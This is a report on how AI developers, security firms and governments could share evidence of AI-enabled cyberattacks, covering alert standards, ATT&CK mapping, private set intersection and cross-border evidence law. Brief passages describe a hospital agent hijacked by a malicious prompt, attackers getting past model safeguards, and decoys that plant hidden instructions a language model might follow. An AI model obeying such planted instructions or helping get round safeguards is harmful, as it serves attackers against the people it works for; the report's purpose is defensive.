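Some of the alerts published so far list the attackers' techniques systematically, while others mention them in passing. Few include indicators. Reports often name a product, such as Claude Code, but omit the model's version and how the attackers got round its safeguards. They can also arrive late, as the GTG-1002 report did.

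Under the proposed standard, an alert would start with what security bulletins normally contain, such as the systems affected, the severity and the possible remedies. It would add the exact model used, the technique that defeated its safeguards, the software that directed the agents and the degree of automation. The standard would define terms such as "degree of automation", so a developer that reported 80 to 90% automation would have to say what it had measured. Each alert would come in a version for people and one for machines. The proposal also calls for rules on timing, which would have to allow for attackers' agents that read the alerts and change their methods.

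For evidence about the attackers, the proposal follows Bianco's pyramid and puts the weight on methods and tools. It gives addresses and file fingerprints a low priority, partly because 79% of the attacks that the security company CrowdStrike detected in 2025 used no malware. It gives the highest priority to behaviour that an attacker cannot avoid. For instance, anyone copying a database has to read it, whatever program they use.

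That ranking suits a defender who wants to block the next attack, but it is less useful for working out whether two past attacks are connected. Published indicators helped Trend Micro do this in Mexico, and an alert standard could require addresses with their dates of use, which take little effort to include.

IAPS suggests that an industry group write the first version because such a group could revise it quickly. Its first choice is the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the Model Context Protocol. The alternative is the Frontier Model Forum, though its membership is small and entirely American. A standards body with an international reputation could take over later. IAPS admits that companies may ignore the standard.

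### What the ATT&CK catalogue leaves out

A standard that gives priority to methods needs names for them. Investigators normally use the codes in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and Anthropic has tested how well these describe attackers who use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched every technique to the catalogue.

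They made 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are the broad aims of an attack, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. Every observation fitted an existing entry, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent that runs an attack from one stage to the next, decides where to go inside a network or carries on without a person.

If Anthropic had sent other developers only a list of GTG-1002's ATT&CK codes, the group would have looked like a fairly ordinary intruder. It had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk and fewer than several rated as low risk. Yet Anthropic gave the group its maximum risk score, 100 out of 100.

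Some codes also narrow a search more than others. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, so a tip that an attacker does this would rule out only about a third of them. 54 accounts had used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network. A tip about lateral movement would leave Anthropic with a list short enough to check by hand.

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for AI-directed behaviour, and in June 2026 they said that Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE. New entries would let different companies record the same behaviour in the same way. But the entries may soon be less useful for telling attackers apart, because Guru and colleagues expect more attackers to build AI-directed systems. Entries would then have to describe how a particular system works, since "uses an AI agent" could fit almost any attacker.

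The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so attackers who stayed hidden may behave differently. The same caution applies to the rise in the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher, from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. According to the study, better detection may explain some of that rise.

### Matching records from different companies

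Even when companies describe what they have seen in the same terms, somebody has to decide which of their records belong together. In the earlier example of an attacker who spread 30 requests over five developers, pooling the records helped only if the five accounts had something in common. The table lists the main things such accounts might share.

| Signal | What a match suggests | How it can mislead | Privacy risk |
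|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | One person or machine used both services | Relay networks and proxies serve many customers | Small for a rented server, larger for a home connection |
| Payment card | One buyer paid for both accounts | The card's owner may be a victim of theft | Large |
| Name of a target in the prompts | Both accounts were attacking the same organisation | The organisation may have hired testers | Could expose a victim that has told nobody |
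| Agent identifier | One agent was active on both platforms | Attackers can steal identifiers or change them | Can reveal who does business with whom |
| Order and timing of an agent's actions | The same software directed both attacks | Unrelated attackers download the same software | Small if the record contains no text |
| Writing style of the prompts | The same person wrote them | Short prompts give little to compare | Very large, since it could unmask anonymous users |

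Agent identifiers hardly exist yet. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that an AI agent carry a lasting digital credential and show it to each service it contacts. The credential would list the agent's operator and permissions, and a registry would confirm that the credential was genuine. In their example, a hospital's agent that sends claims to an insurer asks for a patient's old records, which its credential doesn't allow. The insurer blocks the agent and calls the hospital, which discovers that a malicious prompt has hijacked it. The insurer also sends the agent's identifier to the health sector's ISAC so that others can watch for it.

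This would work well when attackers hijack legitimate companies' agents. It would do much less against attackers who run their own agents, since nobody can make them use a credential. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser may also look like a human user. If most legitimate agents did carry identifiers, a missing one might at least justify a closer look.

Behavioural fingerprints don't need the attacker's cooperation. Research suggests that the tools an agent uses, and its pattern of using them, can leave a recognisable trace in network traffic. That trace may identify the software rather than the person behind it. Trend Micro had this problem in Brazil, where attackers worked much like the group in Mexico but may have had no connection with it.

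Writing style would point to the person more directly, and the IAPS paper mentions it as a line of research. The paper also warns that it threatens everybody's anonymity, and says "sometimes a stone is best left unturned". An exchange that could recognise attackers from their prompts could also recognise dissidents.

Attackers can also have two developers' models each write a harmless-looking half of one program, so neither developer's logs would contain the finished tool. A victim who has a copy could send it to the exchange, and each developer could search its own model's output for a matching half. Kaspersky made a similar comparison between components of Stuxnet and Flame. This matching is likely to work better for long programs than for a few lines that any programmer might write.

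### Comparing lists without showing them

Some of this matching doesn't require anyone to hand over their records. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each have a list of addresses from which attackers have used their models. They want to find the addresses on both lists without revealing the others.

Hashing each address would not hide it. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can quickly hash them all and look up the other company's entries. A safer cryptographic technique is private set intersection. One version relies on the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order.

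In a toy version, each list has three addresses. A public rule turns every address into a number. A secretly chooses the power 3, and B secretly chooses the power 5. After each multiplication, they divide by 47 and keep only the remainder.

| | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| The addresses as numbers | 2, 17, 27 | 2, 34, 36 |
| After the owner applies its secret power | 8, 25, 37 | 32, 7, 18 |
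| After the other company applies its power too | 9, 12, 16 | 9, 14, 4 |

The companies exchange only the numbers in the middle row. B applies its power to A's numbers and sends them back in the same order, while A applies its own power to B's numbers. A then has both sets in the bottom row and sees that 9 is in each. Because 9 is the first number in A's list, A knows that its first address is also on B's list. A cannot work out B's other two addresses because it does not know B's power. B learns only how many addresses A has.

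With numbers this small, A could find B's power by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method, which makes that impractical.

Companies can add up their counts in a similar way. When several developers have matched a customer, each splits its number of suspicious requests into random parts, some of them negative. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Every developer then announces the sum of the parts it holds, and those sums add up to the customer's total. The attacker with six requests at each of five developers shows up with 30, and no developer has seen another's count.

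IAPS mentions secure multi-party computation, the family these methods belong to, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. Private set intersection finds only exact matches, so it would miss a victim's name spelled differently. A dishonest member could also add addresses to its list just to learn whether a rival had flagged them. The exchange could reduce this risk by limiting the length and number of lists. Looser matching, such as on similar behaviour, would take much more computing, and analysts would find it harder to check a result without seeing the evidence.

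### Liability, rivals and free riders

Companies will also want to know what happens if they share something they shouldn't have. In the United States, the 2015 Act protects the sharing of threat indicators, but Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. A global exchange would need comparable protection in many countries. The fraud platforms face a similar question, raised by PPC Land, about who is responsible if a shared signal leads to a wrongful takedown.

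AI developers would also worry about revealing trade secrets. A sensor at a developer's gateway could show how much traffic the developer handles, which of its products are growing and perhaps who its largest customers are. In CRISP, utilities send their data to a government laboratory rather than to one another. An AI exchange could likewise use a neutral analyst, but an American laboratory would hardly seem neutral to a Chinese developer, and European customers might have doubts too.

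The public mandate makes free-riding more tempting, because a company can stay out of an exchange that protects everybody and still benefit. Galloway and colleagues' experiment showed that free-riding is already common among antivirus companies. Fees would bring in money but shut out some of the organisations the exchange is supposed to protect. In June 2026 the Global Signal Exchange introduced a gentler remedy by showing contributors how useful their own signals had proved, which may encourage companies to take more care over what they send. Governments could go further and make contributions a condition of public contracts.

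### False accusations

Mistakes could do more harm in an exchange than inside one company. Suppose the members serve a million business customers, 100 of whom are attackers, and their joint screening catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags one honest customer in a thousand, it will flag about 1,000 honest customers, roughly eleven for each attacker it catches.

Many of the honest users flagged would be security testers, and some would be people whose keys were stolen. A tester whom one developer bans by mistake can use another company's model while he appeals. If the ban spreads through an exchange, he may lose access to every major model on the same day, without knowing which company reported him.

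An exchange could reduce the harm by treating a match as a reason to investigate and leaving each member to decide on bans from its own evidence. Its signals should also expire, since an attacker's address may belong to someone else a few months later. In its June update, the Global Signal Exchange gave members an automatic way to report whether the signals they received were correct. Such reports help only when someone can find out whether a signal was correct, which is easier for a fake shop than for a customer who says he is a security tester.

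### A target for thieves

The exchange would be an attractive target for attackers. A central store could hold attackers' prompts, victims' names, stolen passwords and the rules members use to detect intrusions. A spy who got in could see which of his own campaigns the members had noticed, and change his methods before anyone acted. IAPS therefore treats strong security as a basic requirement.

The exchange would be safer if members kept their own logs and sent only conclusions or scrambled lists, because a thief who broke into the centre would get much less. A federated network would also limit the damage from one break-in. Neither measure would stop a hostile member from joining and asking questions, which is another argument for tiers and careful accreditation. CRISP's experience offers limited help here, because electricity companies rarely have to worry that another participant is working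 for the attackers.

### Models that run outside the exchange

IAPS acknowledges that attacks using open-weight models run on the attacker's own computer would stay hard to observe no matter who joined the exchange. As these models improve, more attackers may run them locally, and the exchange's best source of evidence would shrink.

The network of honeypots would help with these attackers, because a decoy records whoever attacks it, regardless of which model they use or where it runs. Honest users have no reason to touch a decoy, so almost any visitor is suspect. Amazon already runs tens of thousands of decoys in a network called MadPot, which can turn a new threat into protective rules for its customers within half an hour. Amazon also passes findings to governments and internet providers. Other companies' decoys would record other attackers, and comparing the results could show that one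 campaign had reached all of the companies.

Researchers are working on decoys that distinguish AI agents from people. The decoys contain hidden instructions that a person would ignore and a language model might follow, or measure how quickly the visitor responds. Most of these methods are untested against advanced agents that try to avoid detection, and attackers can tell their agents to respond more slowly.

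Decoys are best at catching attackers who scan widely. The FortiGate attacker, who looked for exposed management pages all over the internet, would probably have run into some, but spies targeting a particular ministry might never touch one. To catch them, the exchange would depend on the victim's own records, which is a good reason to keep the response teams and ISACs closely involved.

### Steps in 2026

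IAPS wants the United States Congress to commission a detailed plan for the exchange, as it did for a national AI research resource, and suggests that other countries consider plans of their own. It also recommends that governments and a few companies from different sectors test the sensors or decoys on a small scale. If the legal problems of a global body prove too great, IAPS suggests that the Trump administration's planned AI-ISAC could serve as a starting point.

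Singapore could be a plausible sponsor. Officials at its Cyber Security Agency reviewed the IAPS report closely, and its government was the first to join the Global Signal Exchange. This is some evidence of interest, but not a commitment to pay.

Several of the companies that would have to take part have also taken related steps. Google, Microsoft and Meta share scam signals through the Global Signal Exchange. Anthropic has joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body of online platforms, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum has announced plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership. By including cloud providers and smaller developers, it could test much of the IAPS proposal without a new institution. The test would be more informative if it covered attacks on other people as well as on the members' own models.

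## INTAiC and the law on sharing evidence across borders

The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would need companies in many countries to send one another evidence quickly. In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum, whose white paper described what AI developers and security firms can each see, launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC). INTAiC has an easier task, which is to collect what companies and agencies know about attackers' use of AI and condense it into a yearly report for governments. It doesn't need anyone's logs, so it avoids most of the legal obstacles that investigators face when they trace a campaign from one country to another.

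### What INTAiC collects

The Paris Peace Forum (2026) named ten contributors at the launch, including Microsoft, the security companies Orange Cyberdefense and WithSecure, and the Cyber Threat Alliance. INTERPOL, Google's threat intelligence group and the Frontier Model Forum also contributed to the white paper. The published lists include no Chinese developer. They also omit Anthropic and OpenAI, though both have reported on attackers who used their models.

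INTAiC has five principles. Companies, public agencies, international organisations and civil society take part on equal terms. Membership should extend well beyond the few countries that lead in AI and cybersecurity, though the published lists don't yet reflect this. Partners keep control of their own data. The AI and security communities should come to use the same terms. Reports should come out shortly before diplomats meet.

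The Paris Peace Forum lists five kinds of data that it would like to combine:

- Trends in the abuse of AI models, such as how often attackers get past their safeguards.
- Signs of AI use in attacks, such as malware that changes itself or the success rate of automated phishing.
- Data on software flaws, including how soon after a repair attackers have a working exploit.
- Prices and availability of malicious models, hacking tools and stolen access on criminal markets.
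- Anonymised records of the harm done, from ISACs and from poorly defended targets such as hospitals and charities.

Combining these could answer questions that no contributor could answer alone. For example, if attempts to get past the safeguards of hosted models fell while security firms kept finding more AI-written malware, attackers would probably be moving to open-weight models. An AI developer with only its own data would see just the fall in attempts, and might take it as good news.

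The results will depend on how contributors count incidents. There is no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related, and INTERPOL comments in the white paper that AI is often only one part of a larger crime, which makes countries' figures hard to compare. The white paper reports that AI-enabled operations rose by about 89% in 2025, but that figure comes from one security company's tracking of more than 250 groups, and another company might have counted differently. A synthesis of published reports can also count one campaign several times if companies describe it under different names.

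INTAiC's main product is to be an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, which the Forum promised for its meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 November 2026. The Forum may have presented the index to participants, but no copy seems to have been publicly available by early December.

Two related statements did come out that week. On 9 November the French presidency (the Élysée) published a declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that about 50 participants in talks with President Macron, including heads of government and leaders of AI laboratories, backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents. This support does not establish who would send the alerts.

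### Why a yearly synthesis can't stop a campaign

The Forum chose to make INTAiC a periodic synthesis of what partners already publish or want to contribute, and says it is not a real-time exchange. This makes it easy to join, because a company's lawyers have little reason to object to sharing annual trends.

But none of the five kinds of data includes an attacker's account, a server address or a victim's name, so a hospital couldn't use these trends to search its logs for an attack. A yearly Index would also come too late to help against the fastest intrusions, in which the median time from break-in to data theft was 72 minutes, according to a Unit 42 finding cited in the white paper. Even as a guide to what attackers can do, the Index would date quickly. The white paper reports that, in early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models could finish alone was doubling about every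 four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold between editions.

The Index is more likely to help with slower decisions, such as which sectors need money for defence or which laws need changing. In July the Forum and the French foreign ministry took the subject to a roundtable at the UN. According to a UN transcript, the organiser said it had been a niche topic in 2024 but had since become a "genuine geopolitical object". Diplomats who want to change the rules on evidence will need to know how those rules work during a campaign.

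### A case in four countries

Suppose a man in Recife, Brazil, uses a Californian company's AI model to break into three private hospitals in Portugal. He stores the stolen patient records on servers rented from a Dutch hosting company. The AI developer has his prompts and payment details. The Dutch company has the stolen files and whatever name he gave. The hospitals have records of sign-ins from Dutch IP addresses, and the Brazilian police have no evidence.

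On Monday morning the developer's filters flag the account, and its investigators find the hospitals' names in the prompts. Their fastest option is to write to the hospitals. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects such a warning even though the hospitals are abroad. But the law's definitions exclude foreign governments, so it would not protect a warning to Portugal's national response team, or perhaps one to a state-run hospital. The developer may still send these warnings if no other law or contract forbids it.

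The Stored Communications Act of 1986 might restrict this sharing. It forbids companies that carry, store or process communications for the public from disclosing their contents, with some exceptions. One exception allows disclosure when somebody may be killed or badly hurt, but only to American authorities. Names, payment details and internet addresses are not contents, so a company can give them to foreign police voluntarily. Whether the Act covers AI developers is debatable. A cautious developer would probably send the Portuguese team the server addresses with a short warning, and take the prompts to the FBI.

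With the addresses, the hospitals can block the attacker and look for his earlier sign-ins the same afternoon, without waiting for a court. But all of this depends on the developer noticing the attack and choosing to write. If it doesn't, or if prosecutors need evidence for a trial, the authorities have to use formal powers.

The Portuguese police would first make sure that nobody deletes the logs. Portugal, the Netherlands, Brazil and the United States all belong to the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, whose members keep contact points open day and night for this purpose. A country can ask another to have records preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request, but the records stay where they are.

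The Dutch records are now fairly easy to get. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge in one member state directly order a service provider in another to produce data. The provider normally has ten days, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. If the order asks for the contents of the server, Portugal usually has to notify the Dutch authorities, who can object on limited grounds. Before the regulation, Portugal would have sent the Netherlands a European Investigation Order, which can take 120 days.

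The same regulation might also apply to the Californian developer. Companies that serve customers in the EU must name an office or representative there to receive orders, wherever they keep the data. But apart from communications and internet address services, the regulation mainly covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. The developer could argue that its model answers questions and that saving the conversation is incidental. It could also object that American law forbids it to release the contents, and a court would then have to weigh the two countries' interests. The EU and the United States began negotiating an agreement on such conflicts in 2019, but the talks have been slow.

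Otherwise, Portugal has to use mutual legal assistance, the traditional procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence. A Portuguese prosecutor writes a request, which the country's central authority sends to the US Justice Department. Lawyers there check whether it meets American standards. To obtain the contents of an account, they must show a judge probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. Foreign requests often lack the details needed to show this, so the request may go back to Lisbon for more facts. Once a judge has issued a warrant, the developer sends the data to American officials, who review it and pass it on. The European Commission has estimated that the process takes ten months on average.

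### The CLOUD Act and its two uses

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, confirmed that American authorities can demand data a provider controls even if the data is stored abroad. If the attacker had rented his Dutch servers from Amazon, an American warrant could have covered them. A warrant against a Dutch hosting company with no business in the United States would be much harder to enforce.

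The Act also allows agreements under which a foreign country's authorities can send their orders straight to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. If the three hospitals had been in Manchester, the British police could have gone to the developer directly, provided they weren't targeting an American or anyone in the United States. The Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that Britain had made more than 20,000 requests in the first two years of its agreement, nearly all of them for live interception.

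In practice, Portugal's best chance of getting the prompts quickly may be to persuade the FBI to open its own case. American prosecutors would have grounds to act because a Californian company has been misused. They could get a warrant within days and share what they learn with Portugal. Victims therefore have an advantage if their country has close ties to the FBI, although no treaty provides for it.

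The police also have to find the man in Recife. INTERPOL links the police forces of 196 countries through a secure network, and each country has an office that receives and forwards messages. Portugal can send Brazil a name and an address in minutes. But INTERPOL can't search a house or order a company to hand over records, and no treaty sets a deadline for Brazil's reply. Police usually treat what they receive this way as a lead, and formally request the same material if they want to use it in court. Brazil doesn't extradite its native-born citizens, so it would have to try the man itself, with evidence from three other countries.

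| Route | What it can obtain in this case | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary warning from the developer | Server addresses, the names of targets, a summary of what the attacker did | Hours, if the developer has noticed |
| Budapest Convention contact point | Preservation of logs in the Netherlands and the United States | Hours to days |
| INTERPOL message | Leads from the Brazilian police | Minutes to send, no fixed time for an answer |
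| European Production Order | Customer records and files from the Dutch host | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Nothing for Portugal, though Britain and Australia could use theirs | Far shorter than mutual legal assistance |
| Mutual legal assistance | Prompts and answers from the Californian developer, as evidence for a court | About ten months on average |

All the compulsory routes take longer than the 72 minutes in which a fast attacker can break in and steal data. They also require a criminal case, and therefore a victim who knows about the break-in. Suppose the man also attacked a clinic in Spain that didn't notice. The Portuguese judge can order the Dutch company to produce its customer's files, and the police might find the clinic's records among them. A security team at one of the hospitals might recognise the pattern sooner, but it has no power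 to see those files.

Two newer treaties would speed up some of this. A second protocol to the Budapest Convention, open for signature since 2022, would let police ask foreign companies directly for the names behind accounts. The UN cybercrime convention, which countries began signing in Hanoi in October 2025, would create another network of contact points and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Human rights groups and many technology companies have criticised the UN treaty because repressive governments could use it to request data about their opponents.

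### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which companies often cite as a reason for not sharing evidence of attacks, restricts sharing less than this suggests, at least for the evidence most useful during an attack.

The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include an internet address. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that even an address that changes with each connection can be personal data, if the holder has a legal way to find out who used it. The address of the rented server in the Netherlands could lead to the man in Recife, so a careful lawyer would treat it as personal data.

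However, a company may use and share personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The GDPR's preamble counts network security as such an interest, as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. It lists response teams, network operators and security companies but not AI developers, who could presumably rely on the same reasoning. It also accepts that a company may report a possible crime to the authorities. The Dutch host can therefore give the hospitals the addresses and dates of the attacker's machines. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires member states to make such voluntary exchanges possible.

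Account details need more care, because the GDPR allows only official bodies to handle data about criminal offences, unless a law provides otherwise. A shared list of server addresses raises few problems under this rule, but a list of named people whom several companies suspect of hacking might well break it. The owner of a stolen AI key could be listed by mistake, and would have the right to demand a correction.

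Prompts are the hardest evidence to share, because the attacker in the example may have pasted patients' records into his conversation so that the model could sort them. Health information has special protection, with no exception for the general interest in network security. A company would need another legal ground, or it could remove the patients' details and send only the attacker's instructions. Removing the details takes time, and an automatic tool may miss a name in the middle of a script.

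The GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of the EU. Companies can send it to American firms certified under the Data Privacy Framework, which survived a court challenge in September 2025, though the challenger appealed. For other recipients, they normally need a contract with approved clauses or must qualify for a narrow exception, such as one for important reasons of public interest. A foreign court's order does not by itself justify a transfer, because the GDPR recognises such orders only if they are based on an international agreement, such as a mutual assistance treaty. A European cloud company that received an American warrant directly could therefore be unable to comply with both American and EU law.

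The Californian developer's log is probably less exposed to the GDPR, which applies to foreign companies mainly when they serve or monitor people in the EU. The developer's customer was in Brazil, which has its own data protection law. But the rules on health data could still apply once the patients' records pass through a European office of the company. Sending only the hospitals' names, the dates and the server addresses would avoid that problem and be enough for the first afternoon.

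### Rules that keep data at home

Some countries require companies to store certain data within their borders. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015. Since 2022, India has required companies to keep system logs for 180 days and to report many kinds of incident to its national response team within six hours. Such rules usually require a copy to be kept in the country, so a company can often still send another copy abroad. They make it harder to put all the evidence in one place, because a central database would need a branch in each of these countries.

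China's Data Security Law of 2021 goes further, barring anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the approval of the Chinese authorities. DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, so if the attacker in Recife had used it, a Portuguese judge could not have obtained the prompts unless Beijing agreed. The same is true of any logs DeepSeek has of the Russian-speaking FortiGate attacker.

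### Europe's dependence on American developers

American companies supplied nearly all the evidence that AI developers provided on the campaigns of 2025 and 2026. European ministries were among the targets of GTG-20006, for example, but Anthropic had the logs. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, describe this as part of a wider dependence. Europe relies on American intelligence, cloud services and frontier models to understand and respond to AI-enabled threats, which they argue leaves it less room to act alone in a crisis.

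Csernatoni and Pawlak worry mostly about who controls the models. Their evidence includes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. The company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous killing or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. They conclude that American pressure could change a developer's safeguards without Europe having a say. Their argument also applies to logs. A developer that can be told to withdraw a model from foreigners could presumably also be told not to share certain findings with them, for instance if a warning to a European ministry would reveal what American intelligence knew.

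*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that when Anthropic's two strongest models were withdrawn in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. It recommends that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own infrastructure and keep open-weight models in reserve. If European companies hosted more models themselves, European courts could reach the logs. But attackers choose their own models, so this would help only with those who happened to use a European host.

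Open-weight models could also weaken Europe's position, along with everyone else's. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and the simulated network had no active defenders, so the gap may be different in real attacks. As the gap closes, Europe will benefit less from good relations with American developers.

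CyberScoop notes a similar concern in the United States, that federal agencies rely too heavily on AI companies to explain the technology and its possible threats. But those agencies can get a warrant for a Californian company's records in days.

Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to build its own channels for reporting serious incidents and suspicious behaviour by AI agents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would lead, with national response teams and ISACs taking part. Without these channels, they argue, Europe will struggle to tell an isolated malfunction from the beginning of a campaign. ENISA seems to share their urgency, since Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports the agency's warning that attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw. The proposed channels would gather evidence mainly from victims and from organisations that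 use AI agents, so if an attacker were in Recife, for example, their prompts would still be held in California.

The EU has some leverage because its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, wherever the developers are based. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets a deadline of two to fifteen days for the first report, depending on the harm. An attack that shut down a hospital would probably count as a serious incident, but the theft of documents from a ministry, which is the more typical result of the espionage campaigns, might not.

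### When the attacker's government won't help

The invented case assumed that Brazil wanted to catch the man in Recife. If he had worked for a government, most of the formal ways to get his country's help would have been closed. A state can normally refuse legal assistance that would harm its security or other essential interests, and it is very unlikely to hand over evidence against its own spies. INTERPOL's constitution bars it from matters of a political or military character, which probably rules out much espionage. Even asking for help can do harm, because the attacker's employer can learn from the request what the victims have found.

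Investigators can then use only the records held outside that country. In GTG-1002 those records were good because the attackers had used an American model. If Chinese spies used a Chinese company's model, Beijing could refuse to release the prompts.

A state may also tolerate criminals without directing them. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, and American prosecutors have often charged Russian hackers who remain there, beyond their reach. Russia probably wouldn't have answered a request about the FortiGate attacker, even if the state had no connection with the attacks.

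The US government announced a US-China channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Both governments have reason to use such a channel if an AI system spreads beyond its owner's control, since neither would want the other to mistake an accident for an attack. The channel is less suited to requests for an attacker's logs.

An earlier agreement suggests what to expect. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their countries would answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and set up a hotline for requests that stalled. They also promised that neither government would steal trade secrets to benefit its country's companies. Security firms observed fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise on trade secrets.

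The new channel might work best against attackers whom neither government wants to protect. The FortiGate attacker seems to have been an ordinary criminal, so China had little to lose by letting DeepSeek search its logs for him, and the United States could have offered Claude's logs in return. This trade would also show whether Chinese developers can find and share this kind of record. A Portuguese hospital would have to persuade one of the two governments to ask on its behalf, because no European country is a party to the channel.
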